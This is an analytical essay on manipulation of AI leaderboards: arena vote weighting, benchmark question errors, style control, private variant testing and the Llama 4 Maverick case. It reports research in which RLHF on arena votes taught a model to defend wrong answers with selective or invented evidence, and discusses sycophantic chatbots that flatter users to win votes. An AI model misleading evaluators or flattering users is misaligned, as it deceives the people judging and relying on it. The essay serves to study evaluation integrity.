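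The method would be hard to use in an arena. The judge rated every pair of models eight times on every prompt, for a total of 544,000 ratings, whereas a prompt in an arena usually gets one vote on one pair. The guarantee also covers only exact copies. Near-copies shifted the ratings gradually, and the guarantee wouldn't apply to a hundred different requests in Hungarian.

The method also changes what the ranking measures. Liu and colleagues found that the ratings depend heavily on a few prompts that separate the strongest models, so a rarely asked question can outweigh a common one. An attacker might therefore gain more from one well-chosen new prompt than from hundreds of copies of an existing one.

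### Fixing how much each group counts

A simpler defence is stratification. The organiser sorts prompts into groups, calculates each model's result within each group, and combines the results using fixed weights. Extra prompts in one language make that language's result more precise without increasing its weight. Fleisig and colleagues suggest weighting the groups equally.

In the earlier example, the model wins 65% of battles in one language and 45% in all others. The table shows its win rate before and after a campaign that raises that language's share of votes from 2% to 20%.

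| Weight of the language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Its share of votes | 45.4% | 49.0% |
| Fixed at 2% | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| Equal weights for ten languages | 47.0% | 47.0% |

Equal weights make the campaign useless, but they give the model about 11 extra points even without a campaign. They also make false votes in small groups more powerful. Suppose a leaderboard has 100,000 votes, and a language with 200 of them gets a tenth of the weight. Each vote in that language then has 50 times its normal influence, so an attacker who can recognise the models would cast false votes there.

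Stratifying by language also doesn't correct for a surge of creative requests within one language. The organiser could use finer groups, but each group would have too few votes. The data that Moondra and colleagues used covers 116 languages and ten task categories, which combine into 1,160 groups. Dividing the roughly 108,600 votes among them would leave an average of about 94 each, too few to rank more than 50 models. Arena's categories also overlap, which *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) gives as a reason for not ranking models by category. If a maths problem also counts as creative, the organiser has to decide how to split its weight.

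Kernel smoothing avoids fixed groups by measuring how similar prompts and answers are. In the version that Fleisig and colleagues propose, each answer x gets a smoothed score:

score(x) = the sum, over all recorded answers z, of e^(strength of the model that wrote z) × similarity(x, z)

The chance that an answer wins a battle is then its smoothed score divided by the sum of both answers' smoothed scores. Repeating a battle raises both smoothed scores, so each further copy should move the ranking less. The proposal is theoretical, and the researchers warn that calculating all the similarities may take a lot of computation. The result would also depend on the program that measures similarity, which might treat all Hungarian prompts as alike or sort them by topic.

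Another option is to publish separate rankings by category and let readers choose. A flood of Hungarian prompts then can't affect the English ranking. But each ranking has fewer votes, so it is noisier and easier to move with false votes. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that many apparent differences between models within a category were not statistically meaningful. A provider can also advertise whichever category its model leads.

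Moondra and colleagues propose publishing a small set of rankings. They found that five covered 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking in the set gives the winner a high enough probability. This test is easy to pass, because a ranking with wide gaps between models would, together with its exact reverse, cover nearly every vote.

### Who sets the weights

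Leaving the votes unweighted is also a choice, because it gives the most influence to the people who send the most prompts, and on Arena many of them are programmers. Giving each language the same total weight would make a prompt in Scots count for far more than one in English. Weighting languages by number of speakers would represent the world's population, but not the people who currently use AI.

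An organiser would need to know what people ask AI systems outside the arena to make a ranking represent real use. The providers have the best records of this, but each would benefit from figures that favour the tasks its own model does well. The organiser could also choose weights that suit a favoured company. Publishing the weights before the votes arrive, and changing them only on a set schedule, would make that harder.

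Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets readers select and weight categories of prompts, look at examples, and see how the ranking changes. They tried it with ten people. This suits a company choosing a model for a known task, but newspapers and prediction markets still need a single list. For them, an organiser could show the range of ranks each model would have under several reasonable weightings. The case for ranking a model first is much stronger if it leads under all of them than if it leads only when a third of the prompts are about code.

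### Questions written for a fixed set

Some benchmarks collect questions in advance and put the same ones to every model. Their organisers can set the mix of subjects but depend on the people who write the questions. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI collected difficult questions from experts, offering $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper. They kept a question only if leading AI models failed it, and experts then reviewed it in two rounds. The public set has 2,500 questions.

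Anyone who writes a question knows it before the test and could pass it to a provider to use in training. A few questions can be enough to change the order of two models. On a refined set of 1,000 questions that the organisers released in September 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 71.3%, a gap of nine questions. An organiser can reduce this risk by limiting how many questions it accepts from one person or company and by asking question writers to declare their employers.

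Honest authors can also distort the test, because models fail a question when its official answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong answers. If models solve 80% of the other 950, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. If models solved 95% of the sound questions, the share would be just over half. Reviewers then have to find the errors in questions so specialised that few people can check them. The prizes also give authors a reason to submit anything that models get wrong.

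An audit of Humanity's Last Exam found many such problems. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, AI models and their own reviewers. They accepted 668 as originally published, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had wrong answers, and others were ambiguous or left out necessary information. Across eight models, average accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected benchmark. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, it was 30 to 40 points higher after correction.

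The auditors work for Alibaba, some of them on the team that develops its Qwen models, and they decided which questions to change and what the new answers should be. Alibaba has models to promote, so their count of errors is less reliable than an independent one. But the benchmark does contain errors. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had already estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's organisers partially replicated that finding.

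## Answers made to please the judges

A provider can also raise a model's rank by training it to write the kind of answer voters like, since voters respond to much more than whether an answer is right. The votes are sincere, so an arena's filters and account checks don't detect the manipulation.

### What wins votes

Longer answers win more often. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports a coefficient of 0.249 for length on the scale of Bradley-Terry strengths, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for headers, bold text and lists. If the coefficient is the effect of one standard deviation, the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins about 56% of the time. That advantage is worth 43 points, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's November list.

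Formatting is hard to separate from length, because long answers tend to contain more lists and headings. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined more features using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the models' strengths and the other features. The figure was 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary. Between equally strong models, these advantages are worth 14 to 27 rating points. For bold text, the increase in odds was 16% among people who voted after a single exchange and 3% among those who had continued the conversation. But people choose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other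 ways.

Tone matters too, though the evidence is mixed. For Arena's *Sentiment Control*, an AI model labelled the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them. These win rates don't account for the strength of the model that wrote each answer. In an experiment in *Mind the Style* (2026), one group used a friendly chatbot and another used a direct one, and the friendly chatbot was not rated significantly higher. However, each group rated only one style, whereas visitors to an arena compare answers side by side.

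People also like answers that take their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers, which affirmed their existing views, 9% higher on average. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that 54.6% of 500 people who talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

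The effect looks weaker in recorded votes. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the preferred answers in Chatbot Arena and two other datasets were only somewhat more validating on average than the rejected ones, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate.

### Checking the raters against the truth

Votes alone can't show whether a popular answer is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore used tasks with known answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to train a model on people's preferences. The researchers trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena votes, then trained a small language model to score well with it. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each of the model's answers to questions about a long passage.

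After the training, the evaluators approved of the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. The evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%, and were more confident in these mistakes. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

The evaluators earned twice as much for a correct judgement, so they had more reason to be careful than Arena's visitors do. But they had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the model had only seven billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The experiment shows that training on arena votes can raise approval without raising accuracy, though the effect may be much larger or smaller on Arena now.

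Other researchers have asked experts to rejudge battles. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in discrediting volunteer votes, disagreed with 52% of the 500 LMArena votes it reviewed. In one example, voters preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the rectangular pan is nearly twice as large. Surge AI blames the answer's confident tone, but one example can't establish that, and none of the vote analyses described above measured confidence.

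Independent checks of the votes have had better results. In *Search Arena* (2025), three experts agreed with 68% of a sample of votes on AI systems that search the web, where guessing would give 50%. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), which covers an arena that runs the models' code for voters, two experts agreed with 80.4% and 86.0% of the votes. The experts agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, so the voters did about as well as could be expected. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but votes seem more reliable when people can try out what they are judging.

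### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a model tuned for voters is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025. Meta reported a score of 1,417 on LMArena (now Arena) for "an experimental chat version", in an announcement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025). That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. It was one of 27 pre-launch variants that Singh and colleagues traced to Meta.

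The downloadable Maverick was a different version, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers seen in battles. In an example from Surge AI, the experimental version was asked what time it was and produced several bulleted options with bold text and emojis, but no answer.

Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But readers were not told that the score belonged to a model they couldn't download. Meta replied that it tests many versions of its models and that this one was optimised for chat.

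LMArena responded on 8 April in a statement quoted by Willison. It said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes them as full of long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. According to AiNews, it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

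LMArena promised to update its policies to prevent similar confusion, and it can now remove a model whose released version differs from the one tested. But this rule doesn't stop a provider from tuning a model for voters. Meta could have kept second place under it by releasing the experimental version.

### Style control

Arena's main defence against this kind of tuning is style control, the correction for length and formatting that LMSYS introduced in 2024. It adds style features to the Bradley-Terry model:

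P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …))

Here *a* and *b* are the models' strengths, each *z* measures how the two answers differ in one feature, and each *g* is the effect of that feature on votes. For length,

z = normalised value of (A's length − B's length) / (A's length + B's length)

Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' combined length makes it relative. Before normalisation, a 20-token difference comes to 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

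The software estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together. It can separate them because a model's answers vary from one prompt to the next. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is longer, the software attributes that part of A's success to length. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A's answers are usually one standard deviation longer. The ordinary fit would put A about 43 points ahead, while style control would rate them equally.

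Style control can change a model's rank substantially. In LMSYS's first test, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning style control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

A large change isn't necessarily an improvement, though. Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's rankings with seven tests of ability that don't use votes. The raw ranking had a rank correlation of 0.717 with the broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and also controlling for length and language lowered it to 0.635. The formatting-controlled ranking matched all seven tests slightly less well than the raw one, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

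One possible reason is that if better answers tend to be longer, style control takes away some of the credit they deserve. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which may be both longer and better.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a more successful use of the same idea. Correcting an AI judge's preference for long answers raised the correlation between its ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction brought the AI judge closer to human voters, but the higher correlation doesn't show that either ranking measured ability better.

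### The feature nobody measured

Style control corrects only for features that the organiser measures. Suppose model A always flatters its users, and this adds 0.2 to its advantage in every battle. If none of the *z* terms measures flattery, the software fits the extra wins by raising *a* by 0.2, which gives the model about 35 undeserved points.

Something similar happened with tone. LMSYS's first version of style control did not cover emojis or enthusiasm. When Arena later added them, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in rank, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another arena's ranking, which also controls for loading time, since people may prefer the model that answers faster.

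A provider can read the list of controlled features and look for one that isn't on it. It may not need to look, because training on past votes rewards whatever voters liked, including traits nobody has named. Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, reported that models trained on more Chatbot Arena data had win rates 20–30% higher.

### Why developers keep tuning

Economic models help explain why a developer might tune for a benchmark even if it would rather spend the money elsewhere. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) treat a benchmark as a game. Each developer's model has some underlying quality, and the developer decides how much to spend on training that raises only the model's benchmark score. The developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of this training.

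Under their assumptions, spending can settle at an equilibrium only if nobody does any benchmark-specific training. That equilibrium breaks down if, for any neighbouring pair of ranks,

cost of overtaking the model above < reward for the higher rank − reward for the current rank

If a developer can move up one place for $1 million and the higher place is worth $3 million more, it will pay. The developer it overtakes then has a reason to respond, so spending never reaches a stable level. Chen and colleagues expect this where scores are close together, because a small gain then changes the ranking.

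In a proposed remedy called tune-before-test, the organiser gives every model the same training on the benchmark's task before scoring it. Additional training helps less and less, so a developer that has already trained for the test loses most of its head start.

Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of shared training using five models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and a test of common-sense reasoning. Without it, just 18 extra training steps could change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, it would take at least 384,668. Much less shared training might be enough to discourage developers. If a higher place were worth 1,000 training steps to a developer, the researchers estimated that about four shared steps would make overtaking a rival not worthwhile.

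The figure of 384,668 comes from extending curves far beyond the 3,000 steps the researchers ran, and the experiment used model size as a stand-in for quality. The remedy would also be difficult to apply to Arena, because the organiser would have to be able to train every model, including those that providers keep private. Since Arena has no answer key, the shared training would have to use past votes, which might teach every model to please voters. The leaderboard would also rank the versions produced by this training, which nobody uses.

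*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the same behaviour as a budgeting problem. A developer chooses which of a benchmark's datasets to train on, each with its own cost, and tries to reach first place within a budget. This makes benchmark-specific training comparable to buying votes, with a price for each change in rank.

### Do leaderboards make models alike?

Competing for the same votes could also make models more similar. Donahue and Raghavan show in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (2026) that rewarding win rate can push developers to copy one another's strengths, even when users would gain more from specialized models.

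Suppose an existing model has a quality of 4 at coding and 0 at writing. A newcomer can divide 6 points of quality between the two tasks, and users choose between the models according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The newcomer wins most often by being slightly better than the existing model at both tasks.

| Newcomer's quality (coding, writing) | Average win rate | Weighted win rate | Total quality users receive |
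|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 73% | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 0 and 6 | 51% | 3.0 | 9.9 |

Users would be much better off with the writing specialist, because they could still use the existing model for code. Donahue and Raghavan therefore propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies a model's chance of winning by the quality of its answer. An arena could estimate quality by asking voters to rate the answer they chose, perhaps from 1 to 10. But voters who like flattery would probably rate it highly too, and a dishonest voter could always give the target model a 10.

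Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, are more optimistic. In their model, developers that are good at different things can keep distinct strengths while competing on the same leaderboard. Using Arena scores from March 2024 to September 2026, they found that some differences last. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer scored above what its overall strength would predict in every quarter, or below it in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were consistently better than expected at creative writing.

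From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap in overall performance between the first-ranked and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%. If Chen and colleagues are right, this narrower gap gives developers a stronger reason to tune for small gains.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show that the leaderboard caused either trend. Their method is also poorly suited to detecting a shared habit of pleasing voters. They removed each developer's overall level before comparing its relative strengths, so the comparison wouldn't show a change that made every model equally flattering in every category.

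### Gaming the vote or serving the user

One view is that a provider that optimises for votes is simply giving people what they want. Headings can make an answer easier to use, and a friendly tone may be part of what people want from a chatbot. When LMSYS introduced style control, it also noted that people care about the style of an answer as well as its content. Compar:IA describes its ranking only as a measure of preference.

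Critics reply that a quick vote is a poor measure of what helps people. Surge AI argues that LMArena's visitors skim the answers for a couple of seconds and vote for what looks competent. Even a careful voter may like an answer that harms them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic AI made people more confident in their own position in a dispute and less willing to repair the relationship.

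Neither side can settle this with ordinary voting data. If heavily formatted answers win, voters may be responding to the formatting or to better content that comes with it. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating the two would require an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) used a design that an arena could adapt. The researchers prepared a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, then had a chatbot rewrite both in a warm style, with emotional words, emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" An arena could show voters these versions, then test what they had learned or whether they could complete the task. If warmth gained as many votes for wrong answers as for right ones and left people no better informed, a provider that added it would be gaming any benchmark that claims to measure helpfulness. If people understood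 or remembered the warm answers better, the votes would reflect a benefit to them.

Data on what people do after voting would also help. Willison suggests OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models, as another source of evidence. Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the tokens processed there. This suggests that arena scores are somewhat related to which models people use, but 150 points covers a wide range of models, and some of the traffic comes from programs that choose a model automatically. Repeated use is better evidence of value than a single vote, though people may keep returning to a chatbot because it flatters them.

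### Checking what the answer does

Some newer arenas try to make voters more careful. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes one that counts a vote only if the person had time to read both answers. Of 1,685 votes in its first stage, 1,291 passed its checks. These checks remove votes from people who click without reading, but a careful reader can still prefer an answer that is persuasive and wrong.

Others record what happens when a model does the work. BigCodeArena lets voters run the code before choosing, so they can see whether it works. *DSArena* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that analyse data. It compared 2,038 votes with records of what each agent did and produced, including how long it ran, which software tools it used and what its report contained. Such records can show whether people are rewarding sound work or a longer report with more charts.

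A program can sometimes check the outcome without a vote. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites a checker for Gaia2, a test of AI agents, that compares the agent's actions with those the task requires. When the checker was tested on 450 records labelled by people, 99% of the runs it passed were correct, and it passed 95% of the correct runs. AI judges were less dependable on another test of agents, where their agreement with one another was 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

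Arena's newer rankings for factual accuracy and alignment also reduce its dependence on visitors' impressions. But outcome checks cover only part of what people value. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tested how well models could predict which answer a user of Stack Overflow, a programming forum, would accept. A model using only features that a program could verify scored 0.64, and a fuller model that also considered less easily defined qualities scored 0.76. Correctness checks therefore miss some of what makes an answer useful even for programming questions, and an organiser would still have to ask people to judge a letter of condolence.

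## Private testing, selective publication and the organiser's choices

A provider can tune a model to voters' preferences by training it on their past votes. It can also build several versions, test them all on Arena and release the one that voters like best. Arena allows this through private testing, in which a provider enters an unreleased model under a code name and only that provider sees the results. Publishing only the best result inflates the score even when every vote is honest.

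### Luck in the best of several trials

Suppose a provider enters ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,500. Each copy is tested with different opponents, prompts and voters, so some copies score above 1,500 and others below. If the provider publishes only the highest score, it will typically report about 1,510. A rival that enters only one copy is as likely to score too low as too high.

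For N equally good models,

expected best score = true score + c × s

Here s is the standard error of each score, the typical size of its random error. The multiplier c grows slowly with N, from about 0.6 for two trials to 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for fifty. For a model that wins about half its battles, s is roughly 347 / √n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If each trial gets 3,000 votes, choosing the best of ten adds about 10 points and choosing the best of fifty adds about 14.

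A manipulator would need about 130 false votes to give a model with 3,000 real votes the same 14 points. Fifty trials would produce that gain without any false votes. Volunteers vote for free, so the provider would pay only for building the variants and generating 150,000 answers, which would cost about $220 at the price in the earlier cost example.

New votes gradually remove the error, because they are as likely to be unlucky as lucky. If the organiser keeps the n votes from the trial and adds m new ones, the remaining error is about

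original error × n / (n + m)

If a score has an error of 14 points after 3,000 trial votes, 2,000 new votes reduce the error to about 9 points, and 27,000 new votes reduce it to 1.4. An organiser could remove this error at once by discarding the trial votes and scoring the released model only on new ones, but the model would then join the leaderboard later.

### Real differences between variants

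Providers rarely test identical copies. Near the end of development they usually have several candidates, each trained a little differently, and some really are better at winning votes. An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* combines the two sources of variation:

spread of measured scores = √(σ² + s²)

where σ is the spread of the variants' true scores. The table uses the appendix's example of a 20-point spread and 3,000 votes per variant. The gains are relative to releasing a variant picked at random.

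| Variants tested | Luck, if all are equal | Real gain, if they differ | Luck, if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 points | 16 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 29 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 38 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 43 points | 4 points |

Luck matters less when the variants differ in quality, because the one with the highest measured score is then usually among the best. New votes would remove the gain from luck, shown in the last column, but not the real gain.

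The appendix uses a simpler formula, √(2 ln N), in place of c. This overestimates the gain for small numbers of trials, giving 17.7 points instead of 14.3 for fifty equal variants.

Even a real gain in score can be misleading. Voters do prefer the chosen variant, so its score accurately measures their preferences. But if the variants differ mainly in tone or formatting, the provider has used Arena to find the style that wins the most votes, and the gain is weak evidence of the model's other qualities. A provider that can run 27 trials also has an advantage over an equally skilled provider that runs only one.

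### How many models providers tested in private

*The Leaderboard Illusion* drew attention to this practice in April 2025. Its lead authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and would benefit from limits on its larger rivals. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones. Their co-authors include researchers at Princeton, Stanford and MIT.

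From January to March 2025, the researchers ran a program that collected 5,864 battles on Arena, about 150 a day, and prompted the models to identify themselves. They found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon on the main leaderboard. In a smaller search, they found 16 more from Meta on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from academic labs.

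These counts depend on the models' own answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Some of Arena's experimental routers answered that they were ChatGPT, and models that other companies build on Meta's downloadable Llama models may still identify themselves as Meta's. Still, the researchers published the code names with sample replies and invited corrections. Arena's detailed reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, disputes several of the paper's claims but not the figure of 27.

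The paper also offers indirect evidence that private testing was common before 2025. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model regained the lead a day later. The researchers argue that Google could hardly have developed a new model in a week, so it was probably testing several at once.

The researchers and Arena disagree about whether Arena favoured large companies. The researchers say an "unstated policy" let selected providers test many variants. Arena replies that it published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many as capacity allowed. It says it had tested nine models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

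Arena did have a public policy, but in the same reply it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants, which suggests the existing rules were unclear. Cohere's nine tests don't prove otherwise, since the researchers say Cohere had run no private tests before this study. Nobody has shown that Arena refused a smaller lab. The evidence fits a simpler explanation, that large companies knew they could ask and many others didn't.

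### How much private testing adds

Singh, Nan and colleagues simulated the gain from testing more variants, but the May 2025 revision of their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, gives two different figures. A summary box gives about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text and appendix give about 50 points for twenty. The abstract that the NeurIPS conference later published gives neither figure and no longer names Meta. Their conference slides don't give a figure either.

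The lower figure is more plausible. Gaining 50 points from twenty variants requires a spread of about 27 points in their measured scores. Gaining 100 points from ten requires a spread of about 65, nearly twice the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's November 2026 list. Variants of one model are unlikely to differ that much.

Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, so the simulation provided no evidence about actual scores on the platform. This is a fair criticism of the size of the simulated gain. The simulation still shows that choosing the best variant helps, but only Arena and the providers have the private scores needed to measure how much.

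Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. That is close to the 14 points calculated above for equal variants, so the two sides roughly agree on how much luck can add. Arena calls the effect minimal, but 11 points would have lifted the tenth-ranked model on the November list past at least four others, and the gain is largest at launch.

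Arena attributes any larger gain to real improvement and says a good benchmark should help providers find their best models. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, replies that letting companies choose one score and hide the others encourages them to game the ranking. Both can be true, because a provider benefits from finding the variant voters prefer even if voters reward the wrong things.

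### Two copies of the same model

In a small experiment on the live platform in March 2025, the researchers also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, and complained that the researchers had left them out. The May revision includes them, at roughly ±21 points for both scores. With intervals that wide, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart in about one test in four, so the experiment doesn't reveal a fault in the scoring.

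It does show how a provider can benefit from chance. A company that could choose which score to publish would pick 1,069 and rank four places higher than with its other copy. Arena's claim that there was "no evidence that rankings would differ" is therefore wrong when models are ranked by raw score, though treating overlapping scores as ties could reduce or remove the difference.

In a second test, two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance would not usually produce a gap this large. But the researchers describe the figures as the extremes of the scores the two versions obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

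### Which models get the battles

Private testing is one of several choices by the organiser that affect how much each provider learns from Arena. Another is how often to show each model. In the researchers' sample, Google and OpenAI each had a model that appeared in about 34% of a day's battles. The highest daily share for any model from Reka or the non-profit Allen Institute for AI was just over 3%.

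These figures exaggerate the typical difference because each is the highest rate that any of a provider's models reached on any day. A company with 25 models has more chances of a high figure than a company with one, which is the same selection effect that the paper criticises. OpenAI's figure came from GPT-4.5 immediately after its launch and is based on 34 appearances in 100 battles. But chance can't explain a gap between 34% and 3%.

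Arena said it showed the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give visitors a better experience. That may explain much of the difference. However, Google's figure came from an unreleased model called "enigma", and visitors couldn't use its place on the leaderboard to judge whether it should have appeared in so many battles.

Over the longer period from January 2024 to April 2025, the researchers estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google's 19.2%. Arena objected to a claim that open models received only 8.8%, saying their share was 40.9% according to its own statistics. The figures differ mostly because of how "open" is defined. The revised paper gives 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for 83 open-weight ones, for a total of 38.6%.

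That leaves 61.4% of the data for 119 proprietary models. The average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average open-source one. This imbalance is much smaller than the comparison of daily maximums suggests.

Arena's weighting corrects for differences in how often models are shown, so appearing more often doesn't directly raise a model's score. The provider benefits more from the data it receives.

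### What providers can learn from the data

A provider that runs its models on its own servers can keep every prompt Arena sends them. Under the rules at the time, the developer of a model hosted by another company could request only 20% of the data from that model's battles. Entering more variants also brings in more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one private variant to 19.4% with three.

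A provider with one month's prompts can prepare for some of the next month's battles, because visitors repeat prompts. In 197,217 single-prompt conversations with Cohere's models, an average of 20% of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. About 7% of the December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January.

To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with seven billion parameters. They kept the length of training the same and changed only the share of training examples taken from Chatbot Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena, and used GPT-4o as the judge.

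| Share of training examples from the arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. The training seems to have taught the model to handle the kinds of requests common on the arena without making it more knowledgeable.

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Arena replied that this isn't reliable evidence about its leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. The researchers point out that ArenaHard's rankings had a 98.6% correlation with the arena's. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overrate one trained on prompts like those in the test.

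Arena is therefore right that the result does not show a 112% gain on its leaderboard. The experiment is still good evidence that arena data helps a model on arena-style prompts. Most of the gain came from the first 30% of arena data, so even a provider with a modest amount might benefit. It is unknown whether the training would have won as many human votes.

### Models that disappear

An organiser also has to retire old models, since every battle they appear in is one fewer for current models. In the spring of 2025, Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 models that had been on the public leaderboard were averaging ten battles or fewer. They called these models "silently deprecated".

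That description overstates the number. The two groups must overlap, because 47 and 205 add up to more than 243. If all 47 officially retired models were among the inactive ones, Arena had stopped showing 158 models without listing them as retired, which is still most of the leaderboard. About 80% of proprietary models were inactive, compared with nearly 90% of open ones, so a proprietary model was almost twice as likely to remain active.

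Retiring a model can distort the scores of the models that remain. The researchers simulated four models on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on the first kind but only 20% on the second. Early battles mostly used the first kind, and later ones increasingly used the second. When the researchers removed D halfway through, B kept its easy wins and avoided the later defeats. As a result, B ranked too high, and the final order differed from the one produced when D stayed.

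Arena's real mix of prompts has also shifted, though less sharply than in the simulation. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Arena's reweighting can't correct for this shift, because a retired model has no results on the newer prompts. An organiser could reduce the problem by keeping a few older models in occasional battles, with the small drawback that visitors would sometimes get answers from those models.

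### What Arena changed

The table compares the researchers' five recommendations with Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Shares private results only with the provider, which may withdraw a variant early | No |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Allows multiple variants, subject to capacity | No |
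| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Gives examples of reasons for retirement, with no quotas | No |
| Choose the battles that most reduce uncertainty | Usually gives public models equal chances, with more battles for new and leading ones | Partly |
| List every retired model | Keeps a public list | Yes |

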